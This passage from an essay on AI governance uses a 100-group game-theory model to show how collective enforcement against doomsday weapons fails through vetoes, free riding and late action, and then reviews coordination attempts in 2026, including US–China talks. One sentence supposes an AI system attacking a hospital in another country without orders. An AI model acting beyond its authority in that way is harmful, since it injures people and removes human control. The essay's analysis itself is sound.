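But even if everyone would benefit from the contract, requiring every group to sign gives each one a veto. One group could refuse to sign unless each of the other 99 paid it 7 units. The other groups would still gain 1 unit each by agreeing, while the group that held out would gain about 700. If several groups tried this, there might be no deal. In another discussion of gradual disempowerment, one of the paper's authors gave this as a reason why powerful people might fail to cooperate. Cooperation usually produces gains, and there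 is no clearly correct way to divide them.

The groups could remove the veto by letting the contract bind its signatories once 90 have signed. But if 99 groups sign, the last one gets almost complete protection without contributing. It gains 9.9 units by staying out and only 8 by signing, so each group will hope to be among the few that don't sign.

Unequal size makes free riding easier. Suppose one group owns half of the same total, 5,000 units, and 50 smaller groups own 100 each. The large group expects to lose 500 units to attacks, so it would pay the whole cost of 200 by itself. The small groups would pay nothing and keep everything they own, while the large group would lose 4% of its wealth. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, listed this as one way strategy-stealing can fail. Smaller groups have less reason to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as a lower risk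 of extinction, and may gain a disproportionate share of resources by leaving the cost to others.

A signed contract also has to last. Hobbes thought people could not rely on such promises without a power to enforce them, and if he was right, the groups would need an enforcer before they could create one. They can avoid this for a while by collecting all the money before the police start work. When the payments come up for renewal, a group might stop paying and dare the others to disband the police. The others probably wouldn't, since the 99 groups that kept paying would still gain 7.9 units each. They could tell their AI in advance to end the contract if any group left, and to ignore later orders to save it. That would discourage groups from leaving, but a single mistake about who had paid could then end policing for everyone.

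A successful deal also doesn't guarantee that groups keep their shares. In Wei Dai's button game, the cautious player gave up the whole prize although nobody pressed the button. If one of the 100 groups could credibly threaten to destroy everything, the contract might save the world, but the other groups might still each lose much more than 2 units.

### Groups that would refuse any deal

Some groups will refuse to sign because the ban would cost them more than it saved them. Suppose one of the 100 groups earns its income from biotechnology and would lose 30 units of it under the ban. Policing is worth only 8 units to this group, so signing would leave it 22 units worse off. If each of the other groups paid it about 0.23 units, it would be slightly better off signing, and the others would hardly notice the expense. A loyal AI would be very useful for finding such bargains.

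Money won't persuade a group that wants the destruction itself. Dai gave the example of people who would want to kill everyone to end suffering and could build AI with the same aim. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and thought this might deserve to be listed separately among the ways strategy-stealing can fail.

Carlsmith distinguishes wasteful races, which everyone would rather avoid, from deeper conflicts. This distinction explains why the two kinds of refusal need different treatment. Like everyone else, the biotechnology group wants to be safe from attack, so a better offer can win it over.

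Carlsmith's "locust-like" agents would enjoy an arms race, so others can't offer them a world with fewer weapons as a reward. He compares making concessions to such an agent to cooperating with a program that always betrays its partner. Restraint won't change what the program does next, though it may be admirable between two parties who could learn to trust each other.

Carlsmith says the usual solution to the deeper conflicts is to prevent the dangerous agents from arising or from becoming powerful enough to matter. People might ban the creation of AI with locust-like values, or limit how fast groups may grow or build up their armed forces. He thinks similar questions about control come up when many people can get "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy everything.

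If the 99 groups that want a police force apply it only to themselves, they leave out the group that is most likely to attack. If they apply it to that group too, they use force on a group that never agreed to it, which is collective enforcement in the full sense of the definition. Loyal AI may have helped them do this, but it hasn't removed the need for collective enforcement.

An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested a fairly tolerant version of this, in which people could agree to allow every set of values except locust-like ones. Carlsmith replied that this would help if only a narrow range of values caused trouble, but that people would first have to consider all the other ways strategy-stealing might fail. For example, groups might be at a competitive disadvantage because they refuse to lie, or because they stop to think about whether a plan is cruel.

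The range might also widen over time. Carlsmith points out that people who first want power for something else can come to want it for its own sake, and that those who do may have an advantage over those who don't. If so, all 100 groups could sign willingly today and one of their successors could regret it in fifty years. A contract that relied on everyone's continuing consent would then fail, so even enthusiastic founders would have reason to give the police power over future members who wanted to leave.

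Carlsmith finds this kind of control frightening. He says people who argue for more of it usually imagine their favourite version and may get an incompetent or totalitarian one instead. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint on competition. Loyal AI could make the police possible, but that alone wouldn't settle who would control them.

### Acting before the weapon spreads

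A majority may be able to stop a minority that is still building a weapon, but this becomes much harder once the minority can retaliate with it. Loyal AI therefore helps only if it can arrange enforcement before then.

Suppose that one group can make a doomsday weapon in the first month, two in the second month, three in the third, and so on. Each group that has the weapon has an independent 1% chance per year of using it to destroy everything. If negotiators take a year to create a police force that works perfectly, there is about a 6% chance that somebody destroys everything before the police start work. If they take two years, the chance is about 22%. Doubling the delay more than triples the risk because the groups that got the weapon in the first year still have it in the second, when more groups get it too.

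AI might negotiate in a week a treaty that would take diplomats two years, but people would still have to approve it. A legislature that can't understand the treaty in a week would have to choose between trusting its AI and accepting the delay. If a system that can design the treaty can also design the weapon it is meant to control, some groups may obtain the weapon while others are still reviewing the treaty. Developers could reduce this risk by making AI useful for negotiation and verification before they release systems that are dangerous in biology, though nobody can be sure that the abilities will develop in that order.

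Agreements are also easier to reach early, because nobody has to give up a weapon that doesn't exist yet and most groups don't know whether they would be the first to own it. Once a few groups have it, they have something to lose from a ban and can threaten anyone who tries to impose one. The contract that gained everyone 8 units may then have to include large payments to the armed groups.

In space, enforcement might be impossible if it starts late. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk warned that a race to launch probes could make it harder to put protections against vacuum decay in place everywhere. If a probe left at close to the speed of light before anyone agreed on the rules, police sent later would struggle to catch it. The groups would have to build the rules into the probes before launch, and those in the greatest hurry would be least willing to do that.

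### Attempts at coordination in 2026

Companies and governments tried several times in 2026 to coordinate on the risks of AI, but without the wise and loyal advisers that the argument imagines. Their record is therefore weak evidence about what such advisers could achieve, though it is better evidence about which agreements people find easy and which they avoid.

In February, the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. One would expect this from the example of the 100 groups, since a company that pauses while its competitors keep going makes the whole sacrifice but gets only part of the benefit.

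In September, six large technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Because they signed together, a careful company is less likely to lose business to a careless one. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it resembles a contract that any group can stop honouring, and it doesn't bind companies that never signed.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to both governments' statements, they will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The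 Chinese statement has almost the same wording but calls the technology AI.

A channel for two governments to discuss incidents could be quite valuable. If an AI system in one country attacked a hospital in the other without orders, a quick and believable explanation might prevent retaliation against a government that hadn't planned the attack. Both governments benefit from avoiding a war by mistake, so this is the kind of coordination Carlsmith is optimistic about. But talking doesn't restrict what either country may build, and it has no effect on a laboratory in a third country.

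Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described more specific aims. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent also warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

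After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. An unwritten understanding may still influence what the two leaders do, but inspectors can't check whether an army is following an unwritten rule. Later leaders of either country would also struggle to know exactly what had been agreed.

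Trump said in Shenzhen that people had to watch AI carefully, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. If he meant that literally, he was rejecting collective enforcement between countries. Some American politicians want much more regulation, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called for a pause in the development of advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Unlike the White House accord, a law like that would bind American companies whether they agreed or not, but it wouldn't bind anyone abroad.

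The agreements of 2026 therefore cover things the parties already wanted or could accept with little sacrifice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to set clear limits on military AI before that happens. Governments that wait may still learn from a mistake that kills a few hundred people, but they may not get the chance after the release of a pathogen that kills billions, however good their AI's advice would have been.
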